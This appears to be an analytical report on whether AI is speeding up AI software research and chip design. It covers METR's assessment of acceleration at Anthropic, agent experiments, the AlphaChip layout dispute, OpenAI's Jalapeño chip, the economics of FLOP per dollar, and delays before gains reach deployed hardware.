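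In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Without good supervision, the strong model performs worse than it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute, and they designed all the experiments themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. Efficiency gains that AI finds in small experiments could also fail to transfer cleanly to large models.

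Choosing what to try next is probably harder to automate than running an experiment. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked various models to suggest a next step, without showing them what happened later. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

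### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence so far covers individual tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether this activity has made Anthropic's models improve faster.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data its staff saw, which included measures of progress in both main stages of training, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

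The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined measure of AI performance from earlier sections. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7.

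METR combined the index with the private evidence and concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Different analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

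METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, rather than calculates, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks that other factors probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

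Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which would come closest to showing how much software efficiency has changed. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, though, and published several reasons its estimate might be wrong.

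### How Anthropic's risk report differed

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version also gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

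The measured difference is tiny, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

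Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### What a doubled pace means for software efficiency

METR's twofold figure describes capability. In Ho and colleagues' equation, capability rises in proportion to the total number of doublings in training compute and software efficiency. If this combined growth doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, software efficiency must grow more than twice as fast. If compute and software had each supplied half of the growth, software's growth rate would have to triple, but if software had supplied nearly all of it, the rate would have to little more than double.

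Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that were the most capable available when they were released, and Kaplan says public estimates are usually too high. This suggests that software supplied most of the earlier growth too, so its growth rate would need to come closer to doubling than tripling.

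Even doubling the growth rate would turn sixfold growth a year into 36-fold. It is doubtful that Anthropic needs 36 times less training compute each year for the same abilities, because the index can also rise when models compute for longer before each answer or train on problems like those in the benchmarks. The twofold figure is therefore fairly good evidence that something sped up at Anthropic, but weak evidence of how much more each FLOP now yields.

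Kaplan also doesn't say here whether people or AI systems improved the algorithms, and algorithms can dominate progress in either case. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that better algorithms come partly from running more experiments.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale with reasoning models. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, suggested that this change may explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

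In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for that change. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but about a year later, in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's could have the same cause as OpenAI's, a large increase in reinforcement learning.

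The argument shows that progress can double without much help from AI, but it doesn't prove that this happened at Anthropic. Two similar curves can have different causes, and METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning before it made its 80% guess. A one-time change in training methods should produce one break in the trend and then steady growth, whereas growing help from AI should keep making the trend steeper. Epoch AI has tested for acceleration by fitting several models, including a straight line with one break and curves that keep getting steeper. For Anthropic alone, there is only about a year of data since the break, and nostalgebraist thinks the trend has been roughly straight.

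Research compute is a separate explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use chips to run experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more research compute as well. Suppose both labour and research compute are twice what the old trend would have given. Greenblatt's formula then makes progress twice as fast:

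2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

Measured in doublings, 45% of the speed-up comes from compute. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this reduces the share due to AI labour to less than half. Only the labour share matters for a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, though METR's 80% may be fair if AI is also credited with causing the extra spending on compute. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, crediting AI with 80% of the increase implies that it sped up progress by about 1.7 times, while crediting it with less than half implies less than about 1.45 times.

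Hiring is a less convincing explanation. Research staff have been growing quickly for years, and steady hiring sustains steady progress. Only faster hiring could explain an acceleration. By the same formula, doubling the pace through staff alone would take about 3.5 times as many researchers as the old trend would have supplied. METR saw the company's staffing data, but readers can't tell how far hiring departed from its trend. A smaller rise above that trend could still explain part of the increase.

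If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly during the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, perhaps because it was late to large-scale reinforcement learning, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR lists this possibility among the ways it could be wrong. It also notes that models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

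AI has very likely contributed to software progress, given the trial of Fable 5 and the change in how researchers work. A speed-up of 1.2 to 1.7 times best fits the public evidence, but that range is a judgement. Before METR's assessment, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### What a clean measurement would need

To measure AI's effect on software efficiency, a company would have to hold research compute fixed, change only the AI, and measure the result in training compute saved. None of the studies above does all three. METR randomly assigned the AI in its trial but measured the speed of one script. Its assessment of Anthropic covers the whole company but has no comparison group.

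A company could combine the two approaches by giving two similar groups of researchers the same research compute for three months. One group would use the newest AI and the other a model from a year earlier. An older model is a more practical comparison than no AI, since few researchers would now agree to work without any. The company would then train models with each group's best methods and compare how much compute the models needed to reach the same scores.

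Suppose that over three months, the group with the newest AI reduces the compute its methods need by a factor of 1.57, a pace of sixfold a year, and the other group reduces it by a factor of 1.4. Efficiency would have doubled 0.65 times in the first group and 0.49 times in the other, so the newer AI would have made software progress about a third faster. The groups would have to work separately, because better ideas spreading between them would hide the difference.

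The final comparison would need training runs of several sizes because some methods help only at large scale. It would also need a fixed limit on how long the models may compute before answering. Neither group should have seen the test problems, and some of the problems should have no simple score. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may get better at narrow optimisation problems without improving as much at the broader work that matters to the economy, or even at some of the kinds of research that better algorithms require.

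A company could more cheaply keep a record of every change to its training methods, including how much compute each change saves and what AI contributed to it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. With such a record, a company could distinguish a hundred small improvements to code from one new training method. It would still need a comparison group to estimate how many of the same advances people would have made without AI.

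It would help if companies published their total rate of efficiency growth, even without saying what caused it. Existing estimates differ by about a factor of ten, according to Tadepalli, and each leading company reports different statistics about how AI speeds up its research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, less than half the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues found with benchmarks. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so a company would need to publish the same kind of number for a recent model and a broader set of tasks.

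## What AI already does for chip design and price-performance

Google has used AI to lay out parts of working chips since 2020, but AI's effect on hardware progress is harder to measure than its effect on software. The evidence comes from individual design tasks, companies that sell design tools, and one chip that OpenAI developed unusually quickly with help from its own models. AI is clearly useful in several stages of circuit design, but chipmakers have published much less about its use in factory research, which produced most of the past gains. Nobody can yet identify an acceleration in FLOP per dollar that AI caused.

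Architects first decide what a chip should contain. Engineers then describe its circuits in code, check the code, and turn it into a layout of components and wires. They then send the layout to a factory, which is called tape-out. The factory prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into individual pieces called dies, which go into packages with memory.

### Architecture

Chip architects have to guess what software will need years later, so a finished chip may be a poor fit for the neural networks then in use. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) gives this as a reason to speed up chip design.

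Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* describes an early case of AI inventing part of an architecture. ArchAgent, which researchers at Berkeley built on AlphaEvolve, designs rules for which data a processor should discard from its cache, a small, fast memory, to make room for more. In two days, it found a rule that let processors complete 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle on Google's own workloads than the best earlier rule did. On an older set of tests that researchers had studied heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

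Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, calls this a first sign that language models can design new logic instead of only adjusting settings. But he says "there is still a lot of human guidance". People came up with the high-level ideas and steered the model, which worked out the details. The result is also weak evidence about FLOP per dollar, because a better cache rule doesn't add arithmetic units to a chip.

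### Writing and checking the circuits

Engineers describe circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves and changes at each tick of the chip's clock. Synthesis software converts the code into logic gates. Two pieces of RTL can do the same job but produce circuits of different size, speed and power use. An AI agent can therefore rewrite the code, run the synthesis software, read the measurements and try again, much as it does when speeding up training code.

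*ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu et al., 2026) tested such agents on a multiply-accumulate unit, the circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI chips contain huge numbers of these units, so even a small saving in each one adds up. The agents closed 91% of the gap between a language model's draft and a version that experts had optimised by hand.

Other researchers let the model learn from the measurements. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) updates the model's weights separately for each design, whereas most earlier agents kept the weights fixed. It also describes a rival system, ChipSeek, that cut a combined measure of energy, delay and area to 0.76 of the reference value. If the measure is the product of the three and all improved equally, each fell by only about 9%. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) changes the synthesis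 software as well as the circuit code, and measures which change helps more in each region of the design.

*POET* (2026) starts from a working design and checks each new version against it, to make sure that a smaller circuit still gives the right answers. A new kind of circuit has no such reference, so people still have to decide what counts as correct behaviour. Chip companies also use AI for more routine checks. According to DatacenterDynamics, AMD has been looking at models that check and correct RTL code for good practice and security.

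The three main suppliers of chip design software now all sell AI agents. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites launches by Cadence and Siemens for both design and verification. Synopsys has announced seven specialised agents and plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Cadence says its newer Maestro models give results up to 30% better than a general-purpose model while using as little as a fifth of the tokens (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*).

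*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that suppliers mean different things by "autonomous" and that their agents still rely on older design tools. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) likewise describes language models moving from generating code to coordinating other software. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, is most optimistic about this kind of work. An agent that detects early that a week-long run will fail, and restarts it with better settings, can save a lot of time without designing anything. Markov also told Tom's Hardware that engineers often describe a chip's power network in ordinary language, which took a couple of days to turn into a formal description by hand. With AI it takes a couple of hours, though someone still has to check the output.

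Markov warns that a tool that works in five cases may not work in general. Results from a benchmark that Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released in October 2026 support that caution. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents deliberately made the test hard and sells tools for these tasks, so the score is more useful for tracking progress than for estimating how much of an engineer's job AI can do.

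Even large productivity gains may not make chips improve faster. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that chip complexity grows roughly 50% a year and design productivity about 20%. At those rates, the engineering labor needed to design a new chip grows 25% a year (1.5 / 1.2). An AI tool that tripled productivity would offset about five years of that growth, after which companies would again need larger teams to keep up.

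### Layout and the dispute over AlphaChip

Layout software places a chip's components and connects them with wires. Many of these components are standard cells, small building blocks that designers reuse across chips. Nvidia's Bill Dally told Communications of the ACM that preparing these cells used to take a team of 8 to 10 people weeks or months, and that AI on a single GPU now does it in one night.

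Google's AlphaChip, described in *Nature* in 2021, places a chip's larger blocks, called macros, many of which are memory. It treats the task as a game, starting from an empty grid and putting down one macro at a time. A conventional algorithm then fits clusters of small cells around the macros. AlphaChip's score combines estimates of wire length, crowding and how hard the wires will be to route. AlphaChip gets this score only after the layout is complete, so it needs many attempts to learn which moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists this low sample efficiency as a weakness.

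Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e chip, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that these had shorter wires than its engineers' layouts in all three generations. Shorter wires generally carry signals faster and use less power. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) also describes a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also ranked first more often than the human experts did.

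Outsiders couldn't repeat these comparisons because Google didn't release the TPU blocks. Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* argued that the 2021 paper covered too few blocks, didn't describe the skill or effort of the human designers, and claimed that AlphaChip needs under six hours without counting the time for pre-training on other chip blocks. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had meanwhile rebuilt missing parts of the method and found that commercial software and simulated annealing did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

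Goldie and her co-authors, who helped create AlphaChip, replied that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested outdated chip technology. They also pointed out that Markov had not disclosed a senior job at Synopsys, whose tools compete with AlphaChip, or his role in writing one of the studies he reviewed. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper, and in September 2024 it upheld the paper and published an addendum.

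The San Diego team then reran its tests with most of these objections in mind. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study they have since revised, used the pre-trained version that Google released in 2024, ten times as many collection processes as before, longer training and newer chip technology. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in 7 of 9 cases, while AlphaChip did better in 6 of 9 on a measure of signals that arrive too late. Human experts did better overall in 5 of 6 cases with large designs. These are the results for one of those designs, a four-core processor:

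| Who or what placed the macros | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Power (AlphaChip = 100) | Computing time (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 100 | 100 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 87 | 99 | 896 |
| Human expert | 78 | 98 | – |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 70 | 97 | 2.6 |

Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts in its TPUs is good evidence that they work, since a poor layout would be very expensive. But the public tests don't support the claim that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. They also can't show how well Google's internal version performs on Google's own chips, and Google didn't provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

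The outcome of the dispute matters fairly little for price-performance, because shorter wires save little power. In the table, cutting wire length by 30% reduces power by only 3%. That design uses an old 45-nanometre process, but a smaller processor in 7-nanometre technology shows the same pattern, with wires 13% shorter and power less than 1% lower. Markov accepts that software can do layout. He says that placement algorithms now routinely outperform human designers and that design automation "has always been a type of AI". Software took over many chip research tasks decades ago, which makes the automated share of that research hard to define.

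### Factories, materials and packaging

At Intel, machine learning helps engineers analyse yield (the share of chips that work) and find out why units fail, according to Communications of the ACM. Higher yield lowers the cost of each working chip. But finding faults in an existing process is a different task from inventing the next one, and most of the historical growth in transistor density came from new processes that print smaller features.

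Some of that research is computational. Lithography engineers, for example, calculate how to distort the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly, and AI could speed up such calculations. AI could also suggest new materials for transistors and wires, but a factory would still have to deposit each material, etch it and find out whether it survives the hundreds of other steps in making a chip. Similarly, software can simulate how heat and stress spread through a package, but engineers still have to build and test it. There is not yet a good public basis for estimating how much AI speeds up any of this work.

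AI's best-documented contributions to chip research are in circuit design, which is a problem for the view that automating chip research has the largest effect. That view relies on an r of 5, which comes from transistor density and so mainly describes returns to factory research. If circuit design makes up 40% of chip research, and AI does a quarter of that work and no other chip research, then the automated share of chip research, f, is 10%. But nobody knows whether the returns to that 10% are anywhere near 5.

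### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The strongest case that AI can greatly shorten chip design is Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

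The gap shrinks if one counts from an earlier starting point. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put the time from hiring the first team members to tape-out at about 16 months, which is still fast. They regard this as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively. The effects of these causes can't be separated without a similar team that worked without AI for comparison.

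OpenAI says that AI assistance reduced the area of the matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic, by 10%, and the area of another set of arithmetic circuits by 8%. The redesigned blocks also had better timing and power use than the first versions. Comparing them with first versions overstates AI's contribution, though, because human engineers would have improved those versions too.

### What a 10% smaller chip does to its price

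Saving area on a chip reduces only one of the several costs behind its price. In an imaginary AI chip, the compute die costs $1,000, the memory $3,000, and packaging, testing and other parts $2,000. The seller charges $24,000, four times the total production cost of $6,000.

Making the die 10% smaller lets about 11% more dies fit on each wafer, so each die costs about $100 less. The saving is somewhat larger if defects are common. With an average of 0.5 randomly scattered defects per original die, 61% of the original dies have no defects, compared with 64% of the smaller ones, and the cost per defect-free die falls by 14% instead of 10%. This extra saving is smaller if designers include spare circuits to rescue faulty dies, as OpenAI did.

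The memory costs as much as before, and so does nearly everything else in the package. Total production cost therefore falls from $6,000 to about $5,900, or 1.7%. What the buyer gains depends on the seller:

| What the company does with the saving | Price | Change in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it as profit | $24,000 | None |
| Lowers the price by $100 | $23,900 | +0.4% |
| Keeps the price at four times the cost | $23,600 | +1.7% |
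| Fills the freed area with more circuits | $24,000 | +11% |

The last option helps much more because it spreads the cost of memory, packaging and profit over more arithmetic, but it only works if the chip can power and cool the extra circuits. The 11% gain is in peak speed, so a model that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory would run only a little faster.

Jalapeño's savings apply only to particular blocks of the die. If those blocks fill half the die, it shrinks by only 4% or 5%. On the imaginary chip, that would raise FLOP per dollar by less than 1% if the company passed on the saving as a lower price, or by about 10% if it used the freed space for more of the same circuits.

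Profit margins can affect price-performance more than any of this. If a large AI company had the same imaginary chip made for itself at $12,000, the chip's FLOP per dollar would double without any technical progress. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays closer to production cost. Shan and colleagues likewise attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's lower margins.

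AI could raise FLOP per dollar by making it easier to switch suppliers. Nvidia has long benefited from the large body of software written for its chips. OpenAI's coding models now write much of the low-level software for Jalapeño, and throughput at some settings more than doubled in less than two weeks. If other companies could adapt their software to a new chip that quickly, Nvidia would find it harder to keep its margins high.

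### A design cycle of 18 months instead of 24

Shortening the design cycle barely changes the cost of making each chip. Suppose a design costs $400 million, all of it for engineers' time, and the company sells a million chips. Design then costs $400 per chip, and cutting the engineers' time by a quarter saves $100 per chip, the same as the smaller die. Memory and packaging costs stay the same. A shorter design cycle matters more if it lets the company release better chips more often.

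At 49% a year, price-performance improves about 2.2-fold in 24 months. If each new generation still brought a 2.2-fold gain but arrived every 18 months, annual growth would rise to 70%. This assumes that everything else that goes into a new generation speeds up as much as the design work. If half of the gain, measured in doublings, comes from factory processes, memory and packaging that improve no faster than before, growth would rise only to 59%.

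A shorter cycle could also leave the growth rate unchanged. Suppose architects have new ideas at the same pace as before, and a faster cycle only gets each idea into a chip six months sooner. The latest chips at any date would then have about 22% better price-performance than otherwise, but price-performance would still improve by 49% a year. Companies whose design teams overlap might not release chips more often either. But if faster design helps rivals catch up sooner, the leading seller has less time to charge a premium, and buyers gain through lower margins.

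### How scarcity can hide a technical gain

When buyers want more chips than factories can supply, the price depends on what buyers will pay rather than on production cost. Suppose a new design is 30% faster and costs the same to produce, but a memory shortage keeps the number of chips fixed. If customers will pay 30% more for it, FLOP per dollar doesn't change, even though each FLOP has become 23% cheaper to produce. The seller keeps the whole gain as profit. When supply catches up and the price falls, FLOP per dollar will rise suddenly, even though engineers improved the design earlier.

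Recent sales suggest that shortages have mattered. In the first quarter of 2025, buyers spent $8.7 billion on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips even though the newer GB200 offered nearly 1.8 times as much performance per dollar. A likely reason is that they couldn't get enough GB200s, though some may have had data centres that didn't suit the newer chip.

Electricity can be scarce too. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI designed Jalapeño for performance per watt because power limits the company more than money does. A revised version of the chip, already in production, improves performance per watt by roughly 25%. That is valuable to a company that can't get more electricity, but FLOP per dollar doesn't capture this gain unless the chip also becomes faster or cheaper.

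### Whether the price data show an acceleration

AI agents probably contributed little to the jump in price-performance in Epoch AI's data when Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. If Blackwell took the usual two to three years to develop, engineers did most of the work before agents could help much. The chips that agents are helping to design in 2026 will reach buyers later. For example, OpenAI expects to make most of its first Jalapeño chips towards the end of 2027.

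Google's TPU v6e has 25 AlphaChip layouts and the best price-performance of any chip in the data. But layout changes that reduce power by a few per cent can't explain a lead of this size, and part of the lead comes from the low price that Google pays for the chip.

A moderate acceleration would also not show up in the data. A rise from 49% to 59% a year, as in the example of the shorter design cycle, would fall within Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate. After five years at the higher rate, chips would deliver about 40% more performance per dollar than on the old trend. Changes in Nvidia's prices could hide or produce a gain of that size.

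## How long a gain takes to reach the computers in use

Faster code can help AI researchers on the day someone writes it, while a new way of making transistors can take more than five years to reach a data centre. A discovery doesn't contribute to the feedback loop until AI systems use it, so these delays limit how soon automation could speed up progress in each field, whatever the returns to research.

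### Software: days to months

The quickest software gains don't need a new model. If engineers make the code that runs a model more efficient, they can install it on the company's machines within days, and the same chips can then run more AI researchers. Better prompts and tools are about as quick. Forethought thinks a company could implement and test some of these changes in a day. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that certain improvements made after the main training run have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, so quick gains aren't necessarily small.

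Extra training for a finished model takes days to months. A better method for the main training run takes longest to have an effect, because a company must first train a new model with it, which takes about three months for a leading model. If a company starts a new three-month run as soon as the last one ends and can't change the method partway through, the next run starts an average of six weeks after a discovery and finishes three months later, for a total delay of four and a half months. The company can use the new model for its own research straight away, so a later public release doesn't add to the delay.

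Forethought expects retraining to slow the acceleration only slightly if companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. The delay could be much longer if AI suddenly took over all software research. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents simple simulations of this case, with AI that could double software efficiency in 35 days at its initial level of labour. In the simulations, efficiency reaches infinity after about 5 months without retraining. It takes about 16 months if the first model took 100 days to train and the company spends half its compute on retraining. With a 30-day training run, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it.

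The need for better data can add to the delay. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI surpasses the human experts who now supply some of its training data, it will have to produce its own, higher-quality data, and that this would slow the loop but not stop it.

### From finished design to working data centre

Nvidia's schedule for Vera Rubin, the platform that succeeds Blackwell, gives recent dates for each hardware step. By August 2025, Nvidia had sent the designs to TSMC, which was making the first chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. Engineers test these chips for faults that their simulations missed. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025) cited a report that trial production would begin in October 2025 and that Nvidia would complete the final design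 by March 2026.

Customers received their first samples of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs in early 2026 and had to test the platform before installing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. Production shipments began in August 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), about a year after tape-out. Verdict reported that by then racks were running at several cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft.

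Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter, and the rest came from older chips and other equipment. In *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*, Wccftech expected shipments to keep rising through the first half of 2027.

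Measuring hardware progress by announcement dates can make it look faster than it is. In January 2026, Nvidia (2026) said that Rubin would train mixture-of-experts models with as little as a quarter of the GPUs that Blackwell needs, but the first production shipment was still seven months away.

A chip usually takes two to three years to design, and three to four years in total to get from concept to first shipments. OpenAI expects to make most of the first Jalapeño chips only towards the end of 2027, even though their design phase was unusually short.

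New chips need a building, cooling and a power supply, but they can reuse those of an earlier generation. Nvidia says the Portsmouth campus, where it has secured 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI to use, could go through several generations of chips in 20 years. If a site already uses all its power, its owner has to remove old chips to add new ones, so the gain there depends on how much more work the new chips do per watt.

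### New manufacturing processes and new factories

Rubin's one-year path from tape-out to shipment was possible because TSMC could already make such chips. A new manufacturing process takes far longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build its factories and bring them to full output. A14, which follows TSMC's 2-nanometre process, is scheduled to enter early, higher-risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

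New processes also spread slowly after volume production begins. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025, and two quarters later the process accounted for 3% of the company's wafer revenue. The 3-nanometre process, in volume production since late 2022, accounted for 30%.

Forethought estimates that improvements in chip technology take months to reach the computers in use. That is about right for a new design on an existing production line but much too short for a new process. Forethought notes that TSMC can often start printing a new design without delay, whereas ASML has to build its improved machines and factories have to install them. Davidson's 2023 model used a single one-year delay for both kinds of improvement, which now looks short as an average.

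This difference weakens the case for a fast chip loop, because the high estimate of returns to chip research mainly reflects new manufacturing processes, which have the longest delays.

Making more chips of an existing kind also takes years if it requires a new factory. Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about a possible new competitor, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's own schedules are broadly consistent with his figures.

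TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory by April 2026 and planned to start volume production there in the second half of 2027. By October it was installing equipment and had settled on the third quarter of 2027, according to Zhang (张) in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on that month's earnings call. Even on this faster schedule, volume production would start at least 14 months after the building was finished. TSMC's second factory in Japan is due to start in 2028.

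Some factories seem to reach production much faster. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years later. But TSMC had probably started preparing before the announcement, and it already runs factories in the same science park. A company without such a site, or one using a process it hadn't mastered, would need longer.

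### Stock and flow

Better software can raise the output of all the AI chips already installed, whereas a better chip design affects only the chips that people buy from then on.

Suppose that every AI chip in use delivers one unit of computation per dollar, and that a new chip delivers two. If companies spend as much on the new chip this year as they have spent on all AI chips in the past, half the money in the enlarged fleet has bought one unit per dollar and half has bought two. The average is

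(1 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (1 + 1) = 1.5

If they spend only a fifth as much as in the past, the average is

(1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 1.17

In both cases, a software improvement that doubles efficiency on every chip doubles the fleet's effective compute. The next table shows the fleet's effective compute at the end of the year, with the starting fleet counted as 1.

| What improves this year | Purchases equal all past spending | Purchases equal a fifth of past spending |
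|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.2 |
| New chips deliver twice the FLOP per dollar | 3 | 1.4 |
| Software efficiency doubles | 4 | 2.4 |

If a year's purchases equal a fifth of past spending, the chip improvement adds 0.2 to the total and the software improvement adds 1.2, six times as much. If yearly purchases then stayed constant in dollars, the fleet's average FLOP per dollar would take five years to rise by 50%.

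The two cases correspond to different rates of growth in spending. If spending has doubled every year for a long time, each year's purchases equal all earlier purchases combined, and if it has grown 20% a year for a long time, they equal a fifth of that total. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 110% higher in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, so the industry is close to the first case. In August 2026, Nvidia expected its total revenue to grow about 70% in its 2028 fiscal year, and by November it had raised that forecast, as Shilov reports. Even if spending grew at a steady 70% a year, the fleet average would rise about 1.4-fold in a year when every new chip was twice as good as those already in use.

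Companies switch their purchases to a new chip gradually. At 110% annual growth, the latest quarter's purchases make up about 17% of everything bought so far. Vera Rubin supplied about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its first quarter, or roughly 3% of everything bought so far. A chip that doubled FLOP per dollar and sold at that pace would raise the fleet average by only about 3% in its first quarter.

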